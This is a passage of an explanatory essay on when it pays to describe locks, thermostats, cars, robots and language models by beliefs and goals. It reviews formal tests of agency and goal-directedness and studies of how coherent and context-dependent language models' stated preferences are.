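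The porter can also revise his beliefs and combine them. If a thief steals Anna's key and someone tells the porter, he can stop the thief, telephone Anna, and let her in when she arrives without a key. That one new belief changes several of his actions. Nobody can tell the lock about the theft. A locksmith can replace its pins, but then Anna's old key won't open it, no matter who is holding the key. The porter can also combine his belief that Anna is at the door with his belief that a parcel has come for her, and give her the parcel, whereas the lock can only use its belief that she is at the door to release the bolt.

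To explain why a lock fails, an observer has to look at its parts. A burglar who picks a lock turns the plug gently with one tool and lifts the pins with another. Because no maker can cut the parts perfectly, one pin usually binds before the others, and it stays in place once he lifts it to the right height. He then finds the next pin that binds, and continues until the plug turns. This explains why a piece of bent wire can open the lock but imitating Anna's looks and voice can't, and it suggests how to make a lock that is harder to pick. Saying that the burglar fooled the lock into believing he was the key holder does neither, and saying that a jammed lock wants to open but can't is no more helpful.

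McCarthy describes a fault of this kind in his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was true. A valve had stuck, so the controller couldn't turn off the hot water. Thinking about the thermostats' beliefs had given him two hypotheses to test, but the plumber found the fault by examining the pipes. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it couldn't turn off the water, since it could neither report the failure nor adapt to it. He thought a more advanced system would do both.

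McCarthy does defend one ascription to a broken system. If someone has cut the wires between a thermostat and the furnace, he would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because distinguishing what the thermostat has registered from what the furnace does might help someone repair the system. An electrician could make the same distinction by saying that the thermostat is sending a signal that doesn't reach the furnace.

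The differences between the lock and the porter also affect whether Anna can trust them. Ben-Naïm and colleagues apply Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's definition of trust to the buyer and the seller. Under this definition, Anna trusts the porter to turn strangers away only if she believes that he both can and intends to. She needs separate evidence of his intention, because a capable porter might take bribes. She can ask his previous employer about him, or make sure that he has good reasons to stay honest.

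Any evidence about whether a lock will keep strangers out, such as the thickness of its bolt, is evidence about whether it can. Anna has no separate evidence about what the lock intends, so she might as well drop the requirement about intention. She can then no longer use the premise that agents do what they intend and are able to do, but she can use the mechanical premise that a sound bolt stays where it is. She now relies on the lock without trusting it in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense.

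Some philosophers use "trust" more broadly, so that a climber trusts her rope if she relies on it without questioning whether it will hold. Both uses are common in everyday speech, but only the narrower one distinguishes a porter who is too weak to stop strangers from one who lets them in for money.

### Three cars

Dennett describes how we could come to attribute richer beliefs to a thermostat. At first, it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and its beliefs are about a particular boiler only because someone has attached it to that one. Suppose engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. They also let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each of its beliefs now has more sources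 and more uses, and it would be much harder to use the device on a water tank instead. Dennett thinks that if the engineers kept adding such connections, we would eventually say that it had beliefs about heat and about the particular room it was in.

Three versions of a car show at what point in such a series the mental description begins to predict more. An ordinary car is much like the light switch. An observer could say that when the driver presses the brake pedal, the car believes she wants to stop, and that it always wants what she wants. But "pressing the pedal applies the brakes" predicts the same behaviour. Some owners also ascribe personalities to their cars, but McCarthy, though liberal about ascribing beliefs to machines, says he doesn't support this.

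Suppose the car can also brake in an emergency without the driver. A simple system might divide the distance to an object ahead by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and brake when the result falls below 1.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second, it would brake 15 metres from a stationary object. An observer could naturally say that the car believes it is about to hit something and wants to avoid it, but this would lead the observer to expect actions the car doesn't take. A driver who wanted to avoid a collision might also steer into an empty lane, sound the horn or slow down before a blind bend, whereas this car only brakes, and only when the result falls below 1.5 seconds.

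An emergency system that uses a camera to recognise pedestrians is a better candidate. Pedestrians may be tall or short, carry umbrellas or push prams, and no simple rule about pixel brightness covers them all. The images that make the car brake may have nothing in common except that they show a pedestrian or something that looks like one, so they have the kind of unity that Bennett requires of an animal's situations. But the car has only one response. "It brakes if there seems to be a pedestrian ahead" predicts everything that a belief and a goal would, without wrongly suggesting that the car will try something else if braking isn't enough.

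The mental description begins to predict more when the car's actions depend on many combinations of beliefs and goals. Suppose a self-driving car always takes the quickest route it believes is open. It can go from its garage to any of 50 destinations, and ten of the roads in town are sometimes closed. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of open and closed roads, so a complete list of the car's routes would have 51,200 entries. An observer with a map can work out any of these routes from the destination and the car's beliefs about the ten roads.

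Describing the lock by its beliefs and goal is no shorter than listing its cases. It can believe that the key holder is at the door, that a stranger is there or that nobody is, and it has one goal, so an observer needs three beliefs and a goal to cover three cases. The car can combine any of the 50 destinations with any set of beliefs. As the town grows, the number of cases therefore multiplies, while the number of beliefs and goals the observer has to track grows only by addition.

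The observer can also predict what the car will do when it is wrong about the roads. If it receives a false report that the bridge is closed, it will take the long way to the station, and to the hospital if the next passenger wants to go there. Once the report is corrected, it will use the bridge for both journeys. A list that paired the actual state of the roads with the car's routes would give the wrong routes for the journeys before the correction.

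An engineer can make the same predictions from the design stance, but her description still includes the car's beliefs and goal under other names. She would say that the car's planning program finds the quickest path to the stored destination, using only roads that it hasn't marked as closed. The marks are the beliefs, since they represent the roads and can be wrong. The stored destination is the goal, which varies from one journey to the next, and the program combines it with the marks to find a route. The passenger chooses the destination, just as an owner chooses what a lock is for, but an observer still needs to know the current destination to predict the car's route.

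Beliefs and goals are not always useful for predicting what a self-driving car will do. A timetable is enough to predict the movements of a driverless shuttle on a fixed loop. A car that had learned its routes from examples might keep avoiding the bridge out of habit, even after the report was corrected. An observer can test whether a car's beliefs and goals predict its route by changing the destination or the report and checking whether the route changes as expected. Even if it does, he can't use them to predict how hard the car will brake or what it will do if someone scratches its camera lens.

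### Seeing purposes in objects

People readily ascribe purposes to objects, even when this doesn't help them predict anything. *Mentalizing Objects* (Rose, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants read short stories and judged whether some things made up a single object, or whether an object had survived a change. In one story, Jones ties a rope to an old water heater but can't move it, so he ties on a second piece of rope. Participants were more inclined to say that the two pieces of rope made up a single object if the heater then moved than if it didn't.

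In another story, a sailor gradually replaces every part of his ship and then builds a second ship from the old parts. Participants disagreed about which ship was the original, but when only one worked perfectly, they chose that one. Participants also read about a glowing rock that a hammer blow broke into three pieces. They thought the rock survived if the microorganisms inside it could then reach the minerals they fed on and it resumed glowing, but not if it went dark.

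Rose concludes that people have "a full-blown mentalistic view of objects", in which they look for intentions and goals even in events that involve no agents. Other researchers disagree. Korman and Carmichael think participants consider what the object's maker intended, and De Freitas and colleagues think they consider which of its features are good. Rose replies to Korman and Carmichael that people also take purposes into account when a story involves no maker. In one example, sulphur dioxide replaced much of the water in a cloud forest. Participants were more likely to say that the forest had survived if it still maintained the local habitat.

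These experiments are good evidence that purposes affect how people count and identify objects. They are weaker evidence that people ascribe mental attitudes to objects, because someone can think that a rope is for moving a heater without thinking that the rope wants to move it. One study that Rose cites comes closer to showing that people ascribe such attitudes. In its story, a mechanism in a plant released so much toxin that the plant died. Participants were more likely to say that the mechanism caused the death if the story said it released the excess toxin intentionally rather than accidentally. But the researchers supplied the word "intentionally", so the result doesn't show that participants would have used it themselves.

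Shoham cites Piaget's finding that children of about four to six claim that clouds move because they follow us, and that older children stop giving such explanations. He sees a similar change in the history of science. McCarthy's example from that history shows the harm such explanations can do. Some people thought lightning struck churches because God was displeased with the congregation, and others thought evil spirits of the air were attacking. By McCarthy's account, lightning rods took a hundred years to fully replace prayer as a way to protect churches.

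Yet an electrician who ascribed wants to lightning gave Dennett sensible advice about protecting his water pump. He said that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes takes a second-best path by mistake, so Dennett should give it a better and more obvious path than the pump. The advice was good because the electrician already knew how electric current behaves and ascribed a want that matched.

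## Formal tests of when a system is worth treating as an agent

We can compare mental and mechanistic descriptions by counting the bits each one takes. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, so naming one of *n* equally likely things takes log₂ *n* bits.

Suppose a lock accepts exactly one of ten keys. If the observer already knows what locks do, the mechanistic description "It opens for key 7" takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The mental description "It wants to admit the holder of key 7" takes the same number of bits, because it names the same key. But predicting the lock's behaviour from the mental description requires a planner, a program that works out actions from goals and beliefs. The mental description is therefore longer by the length of the planner.

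Suppose a toy robot on a grid of 100 cells always heads for the same cell. It can move up, down, left or right, so a table of its moves takes two bits per cell, or 200 bits. A goal-based description takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to name the goal cell, plus the bits for a planner that works out the moves. This description is shorter than the table if the planner takes fewer than about 193 bits, and an observer can reuse the planner for other robots.

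The true saving may be smaller. On an open grid, the robot has two equally good moves from each of the 81 cells outside the goal's row and column. If it chooses between them without a pattern, the observer needs another 81 bits to record its choices. If there is a pattern, a mechanical rule may do better than the table. The rule "Go sideways to column 7, then up or down to row 3" predicts every move, takes 6.6 bits for the two numbers and needs no planner.

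That rule fails in a maze, where the robot may have to move away from its goal to get around a wall. A planner with a map of the walls can still find the way. If someone keeps rearranging the walls and the robot still reaches the same cell, describing its moves in ten layouts takes ten tables, or 2,000 bits, while specifying its goal still takes only 6.6 bits.

Few tables have such a short description. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible tables, and fewer than one in 2¹¹⁰ of them would take the robot to any single cell by a shortest route across the open grid. An observer can always ascribe to the robot the goal of making exactly the moves in its table, but stating that goal takes as many bits as the table itself.

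### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. They describe a *device* by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by the function it tries to maximise. In their most general version, a description that takes *ℓ* bits has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*ℓ*), so each extra bit halves it. The observer starts with even odds between agent and device and applies Bayes' rule:

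*P*(agent given behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer considers, weighted by each agent's prior probability, and *D* is the same average for devices.

Nobody can compute the general version, and it also limits how much better an agent description can do than a device description. A planner is itself a program, so "run this planner with cell 73 as the goal" describes a device. The shortest device description is therefore longer than the agent description by at most roughly the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. But this gives agent descriptions an unfair advantage, because the method does not count the time spent planning, so they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal to compensate.

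Their experiments used much smaller classes. A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible agents had four goals, one for each balloon, and sometimes made mistakes. The possible devices chose each move based only on what was in the cell ahead and which way they had last moved. These two facts can combine in 24 ways, so each device was a table with 24 entries and could include some randomness.

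The researchers then calculated how well each class fitted various paths. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
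| Along the walls, turning whenever one is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The difference of 6.85 in the second row means that the path is about 940 times as probable if the system is an agent as it is if the system is a device. The slow route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a device would have been very unlikely to get there.

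The path that changes direction looks like an agent's only if the observer assumes that agents can change their goals. In the model that gives 30.30, the goal changes at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). With a fixed goal, the figure is 92.14, and the path would have looked more like a device's.

For the random path, the method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But assigning each move a probability of one quarter gives a score of 138.63, better than either class. The method can therefore give one description a high probability even when both are worse than guessing.

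Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is a device, because someone who said it wanted to reach the ground would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead, would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

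The result depends heavily on which devices the observer considers, as applying the formulas from the grid experiment to the lock shows. Suppose someone tries each of the ten keys ten times, and only key 7 ever opens it. If devices have to learn the right response to each key separately, the ten results for one key have a probability of 1/11, and all 100 results have a probability of (1/11)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. If there are ten possible agents, each wanting to admit the holder of a different key, the probability is 1/10 for the right goal times 1/101 for acting on it 100 times without a mistake, or about 1/1,000. The odds are then about 26 million to one in favor of the lock being an agent. If the observer instead considers ten devices with rules of the form "open for key *k* and no other", and allows for mistakes in the same way, the two classes fit the results equally well and the odds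 are even.

McGregor and colleagues prove that any deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, which they see as another challenge for this method. If agents can behave in any deterministic way, no such behaviour can show by itself that a system is a device. The method can still favour devices by giving contrived goals a low prior, as the general version does, or by leaving them out, as the grid experiment did, but the result then depends largely on the observer's prior.

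### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to judging a system by how much attributing a goal to it shortens the description of its behaviour. First, if the system makes a single yes-or-no choice, that description is already too short for any goal to shorten it. Second, a record of what a system did isn't enough to distinguish an agent from something that is optimal by accident, such as a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe.

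"Discovering Agents" instead proposes that a system is an agent when it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe isn't an agent by this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

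An experimenter now swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. Choosing left then gets the cheese with probability 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch to left. It will also switch if the experimenter keeps the original cheese probabilities but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the opposite way from the one it chose three times in four.

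The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by breaking causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into algorithms that label some variables as decisions and others as utilities. They prove that the labels are correct under assumptions including that agents always choose optimally, that the experimenter can change how any variable depends on its causes, and that no two agents share a utility. The last assumption fails when a robot is helping a person get what she wants, and the algorithm then counts the two as one agent.

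We can apply the same test to the lock on Anna's front door. Suppose a builder connects the bolt backwards, so that the door is locked when the plug turns and unlocked when it doesn't. A lock that adapted to let Anna in would stop its plug from turning for her key. The real lock still lets the plug turn, which keeps her out, so it isn't an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore together count as an agent by this definition, as do the lock and its locksmith.

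This also applies to programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a program to increase its reward. After training, the program generally doesn't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. If the actions had had those effects during training, the training process would have adapted by producing a different program. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

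It can be hard to tell whether a system has failed the test or just doesn't know about the change. Suppose an electrician swaps the buttons that open and lock the front door of Anna's building. A porter who hasn't heard about this will press the wrong one, much as the thermostat does. If someone tells him, he will press the other button. An observer may not know how to inform an unfamiliar machine of a change, or how long it needs to learn.

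*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with *Discovering Agents*, makes a different criticism. The algorithms require the observer to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as *mechanisms*, which determine how other variables behave. The paper shows that an observer can describe essentially the same mouse with or without these labels, and that the algorithms find an agent only if the labels are there.

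### Doing better than chance

MacDermott and colleagues also wanted a measure that comes in degrees, because they think agency does. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing. The prediction comes from the softmax rule, in which *b* sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. For a single decision with *n* possible actions, the score is:

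goal-directedness = max over *b* of E[ln *P_b*(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

*P_b* is the probability that the softmax rule gives to the action the system takes, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. The observer uses whichever *b* predicts best, so the system doesn't have to be good at achieving the goal. If there are several decisions, the observer adds up their scores, and the softmax rule accounts for later rewards.

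Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1.

1. Under the softmax rule, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *e^b*/(*e^b* + *e*^(−*b*)).
2. The best prediction makes this probability 0.8, which requires *b* = ln 2, or about 0.69.
3. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
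4. A guess assigns each direction a probability of one half, and ln 0.5 = −0.69.
5. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that went away from the cheese with probability 0.8 would also score 0.19, because *b* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident. They note that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it.

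Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, because *b* adjusts to compensate. The score is zero for any goal the system can't affect. If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can try a family of utility functions and take the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square upward. They first varied how often the agent departed from its best policy. Its score for the intended goal was 2.4 when it departed 10% of the time, 0.20 at 50%, and below 0.01 at 70% or more.

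They then enlarged the goal from one square to a region extending up to four squares along two edges, and each time measured an optimal policy:

| Length of the goal region | Score for the intended goal | Highest score found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But the scores in the last column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the region, and a goal that includes only those squares predicts its route better than the whole region does. The designer's description of the goal may therefore not be the best one for predicting what the agent does. In the first row, the search found no goal as good as the intended one, although it should have been able to do at least as well. The search used a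 neural network to represent possible goals, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it can miss the best one, so its scores are only lower bounds.

The score also depends on which variables the goal can include. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the observer can say that the system wants to do exactly what it does. If the goal leaves out something the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as a measure of how much evidence the chosen variables provide that the system has a goal, so a low score doesn't show that it has none. They also point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a difference in one early move leads them to different parts of the environment.

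Even with sensible variables, a high score doesn't show that a mental description is worth having. Suppose the lock's goal is for the door to open for the matching key and stay shut for every other key. The lock can either release the bolt or hold it, and it always does whichever is best for this goal, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 each time someone tries a key. The goal predicts the lock's behavior much better than guessing does, but no better than the rule "it opens for key 7". The score doesn't reflect this because it compares the goal only with chance.

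### Beliefs that fit the machine

Biehl and Virgo don't compare predictions. They assume that the observer already knows a machine's internal states, how its inputs change them and which action each state produces. The observer then looks for a decision problem that the machine could be solving, and for a map that assigns to each internal state a belief about the problem's hidden state. The map and the problem must meet two conditions:

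- whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new state's belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives; and
- in every state, the machine takes the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

The tiger problem, in which an agent can listen before choosing a door and hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time, gives a simple example. Suppose a machine has a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one when it hears the tiger on the left and down by one when it hears it on the right. The observer maps 0 to a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, 1 to 0.85 and 2 to 0.97. If the counter is at 1 and the machine hears the tiger on the left again, Bayes' rule gives

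(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97

which matches the belief for 2. The machine meets the second condition if it opens the right-hand door at 2. If it opened the door at 1, it would still meet the first condition but not the second, although its policy might be optimal for a less dangerous tiger.

Biehl and Virgo give the example of a machine whose state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. It takes one action if *m* is below 0.1188 and another if it isn't. After the second action, one of its two possible inputs changes *m* to 9/5 − 72/(5*m* + 60). The machine is solving a problem that Sondik published in 1978, though the arithmetic looks arbitrary. Its state *m* is the probability it assigns to the first of the problem's two hidden states. If *m* is 0.5, the formula and Bayes' rule both give 0.648.

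The ascribed beliefs don't have to be true. Both conditions concern only the machine and the problem the observer has chosen, so a machine can meet them even if the world is nothing like what it supposedly believes. This is reasonable, since agents can be wrong, but it also makes the conditions far too easy to meet. An observer can choose a problem with one hidden state and a reward that is always zero. Every machine then meets both conditions, because only one belief is possible and every action is optimal.

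The lock would still pass if an observer excluded such trivial problems. She could interpret the state in which its plug can turn as certainty that the key holder is at the door, and its other state as certainty that the key holder isn't. But a person who revises her beliefs sensibly and only roughly in line with Bayes' rule would fail, because the first condition requires exact updating. Biehl and Virgo say they adopted such restrictions for precision, not because they are realistic.

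McGregor and colleagues' *Formalising the intentional stance 1* uses only outward behaviour, though it assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer may ascribe a goal and beliefs to the system if its behaviour is optimal given them. Every deterministic system meets this test, because the observer can always say that it believes any other behaviour would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would ever be a useful explanation, and acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which ascriptions are better than others.

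They suspect that the answer lies in *bounded rationality*, acting as well as one's limits allow. Suppose a driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but can't tell the junctions apart or remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns or always goes straight on, he is certain to fail. His best policy is to turn with probability one half each time, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Without limits on memory, a random policy is never the only optimal one, but here it is. McGregor and colleagues show that in a version of this problem, an observer can't ascribe beliefs to the driver that update from one junction to the next in the way their theory normally allows. Considering an agent's limits can therefore rule out ascriptions as well as permit them.

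### Comparing the verdicts

We can apply the first three methods to the same systems. The consistency conditions don't distinguish between these systems, because each has at least a trivial interpretation.

| System | Agent or device? | Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock that blocks a pipe | Even odds | No | Zero, or the maximum if it "could" let water through |
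| A lock | Even odds against a rule that names the key | Not without its locksmith | The maximum |
| A thermostat | Close to even | Not without its designer | High |
| A robot that moves at random | Device, with probability 0.92 | No | About zero |
| A robot with a stored table of moves that lead to one cell of a maze | Agent, unless the observer considers devices with such tables | Not without its programmer | High |
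| A car that plans its route from a map | Agent | Yes, if it learns of the change | High |

Orseau and colleagues calculated the result for the random robot and discussed the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues discussed the rock and the thermostat. The other entries follow from applying the definitions. The rock has even odds because it always does the same thing, which "it stays put" predicts exactly as well as "it wants to block the pipe".

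The methods disagree most about the lock and the robot with the stored table, because each tests a mental description differently. MacDermott and colleagues compare it with guessing, and both systems are easy to predict from a goal. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would adapt if circumstances changed, and neither would. Orseau and colleagues compare the mental description with mechanical ones. This is closest to asking whether the mental description is worth having, but the result is only as good as the mechanical descriptions the observer thought of.

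The comparison with mechanical descriptions is closely connected to the adaptation test. If someone moves the walls of the maze, the robot with the stored table will walk into them, and its old table will still describe it perfectly. A robot that plans its own route will find a new one, and an observer who describes it with a table instead of a planner will need a new table. Describing a system by its goal can therefore save many bits when the system adapts to many different circumstances. The observer gains little by describing the robot with the stored table as an agent, even if a goal is the shortest description of what it has done so far, because that description fails as soon as the walls move.

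The methods could also be used together. An observer could find a goal that predicts a system's past behaviour, change the effects of the system's actions, and check whether the same goal still predicts its behaviour better than the best mechanical rule she can find. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that measuring their score after such changes might separate true goals from those that only fit the behaviour in one environment.

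### Choosing what to include

All these verdicts depend on what the observer counts as the system and its environment. The thermostat alone fails the adaptation test but passes it with its designer, although nothing about the device has changed. Kenton and colleagues show that leaving a variable out of the model can have a similar effect. They consider three variables, a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct:

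- If an observer includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is its goal.
- If she leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and correct readings are still the goal.
- If she leaves out the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer becomes the goal.

None of these models is wrong. Someone chose the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer, and chose that kind of thermometer to get correct readings. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a *frame*, and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame.

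The rock's score depends on a similar choice by the observer. If she says the rock had only one possible action, ln(1/*n*) is zero and so is the score. If she says it could also have let the water through, it has picked the better of two actions every time. The formula can't show whether the second action was really available.

Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition of agency also depends on the observer's prior, or background knowledge, and they call it relative for this reason. For example, an observer who knows a lot about locks will have a short mechanical description of one ready, but someone who has never seen a lock and is used to dealing with porters may not.

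The verdicts still aren't arbitrary, because once an observer has chosen the system, the variables and the prior, the verdict follows from how the system behaves and, for the adaptation test, how it would behave under other conditions. Two observers who disagree can check whether they made the same choices. If one calls the thermostat an agent and the other doesn't, they may both expect it to go on cooling a cold room and differ only over whether to include the designer in the system.

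The observer's purpose often determines what to include in the system. If Anna wants to know whether her door will stay shut against a thief who has stolen her key, she should consider only the lock, which won't adapt. If an insurance company wants to know how easy it will be to break into houses in ten years, it should include the locksmiths, because they will change their designs when burglars find a new way to pick locks.

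## Language models described by beliefs and goals

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train a large neural network to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The network stores what it learns in billions of numbers called weights. The developers can look at all the weights but can't yet work out from them what the model will write. Observers usually won't find a simple mechanical rule for the model's behavior like the one for the lock on Anna's door.

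People readily describe language models as having beliefs and preferences because the models write phrases like "I believe" and "I would prefer". When a person says she prefers tea, we expect her to order tea. Whether a model's statements are similarly connected to the rest of its behaviour is an empirical question, and what it writes also varies with the prompt, the text it receives. As with the woman with the umbrella, the test is whether the ascribed attitudes predict behaviour that the observer didn't use to ascribe them.

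### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each pair in both orders and looked for utilities that would fit the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

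*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, turns 0 into a probability of 0.5 and 1 into 0.84. Like the softmax rule, the formula makes better options more likely to be chosen, but not certain.

Such a model fits poorly if preferences often form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. If a language model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

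The basic result still holds for models newer than the ones in that study, which included GPT-4o. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit.

However, these were more choices of the same kind. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) instead varied the outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, from least to most desirable. For example, the versions of one outcome might range from a country that tolerates minority worship in private homes to one that protects it everywhere. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a better version less often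 than a worse one when both are compared with the same unrelated outcome.

On average, only 59.5 per cent of the resulting sequences met this condition. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 per cent with reasoning (when it could write out intermediate steps before answering). GPT-5.4 reached 58.6 per cent with reasoning and 41.3 per cent without. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so their rankings contradicted their direct choices.

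The condition is very strict, since a single dip from 50 to 48 per cent in a sequence of seven counts as a failure. Most sequences still rose overall, and a version's position on its ladder helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. An observer can therefore rely on the fitted preferences for large differences but not for small ones. The preferences are also less reliable on contested subjects. With reasoning on, 89 per cent of sequences about life and species were in order, but only 43 per cent of those about religion.

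Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models get larger, but Ajayi and colleagues did not. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full-sized GPT-5.4. Within that family, reasoning made more difference than size, although reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score.

### The same question in another setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when they rephrased the questions or translated them into other languages. But *From Stability to Inconsistency*, a 2025 study of moral preferences, sampled several phrasings of each question and found inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden.

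Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead varied the task in which the question appeared. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ranking of outcomes mostly stayed the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A median-sized change would turn a ten-to-one rate into about four to one or twenty-five to one.

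Asking the question without a task isn't a neutral baseline either. When ranking countries on matters such as which has better "vibes", all five models favoured rich northern countries more strongly without a task than on average across the settings.

This doesn't quite show that the models' preferences change. A journalist makes different choices when she writes a politician's speech than when she writes in her diary, though her preferences may be the same. The video script required the model to write in the first person as the user, so its answers there may be guesses about what such a user would say. But to predict the next script, an observer needs to know the preferences that appear in scripts, whether or not they are the model's own.

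### Whether preferences affect effort

A model can choose an outcome without any effort, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had chosen. They asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prompts.

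The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
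| Winning funds something harmful | No funding mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Utilities that predicted 94 per cent of new choices predicted nothing about the quality of the work.

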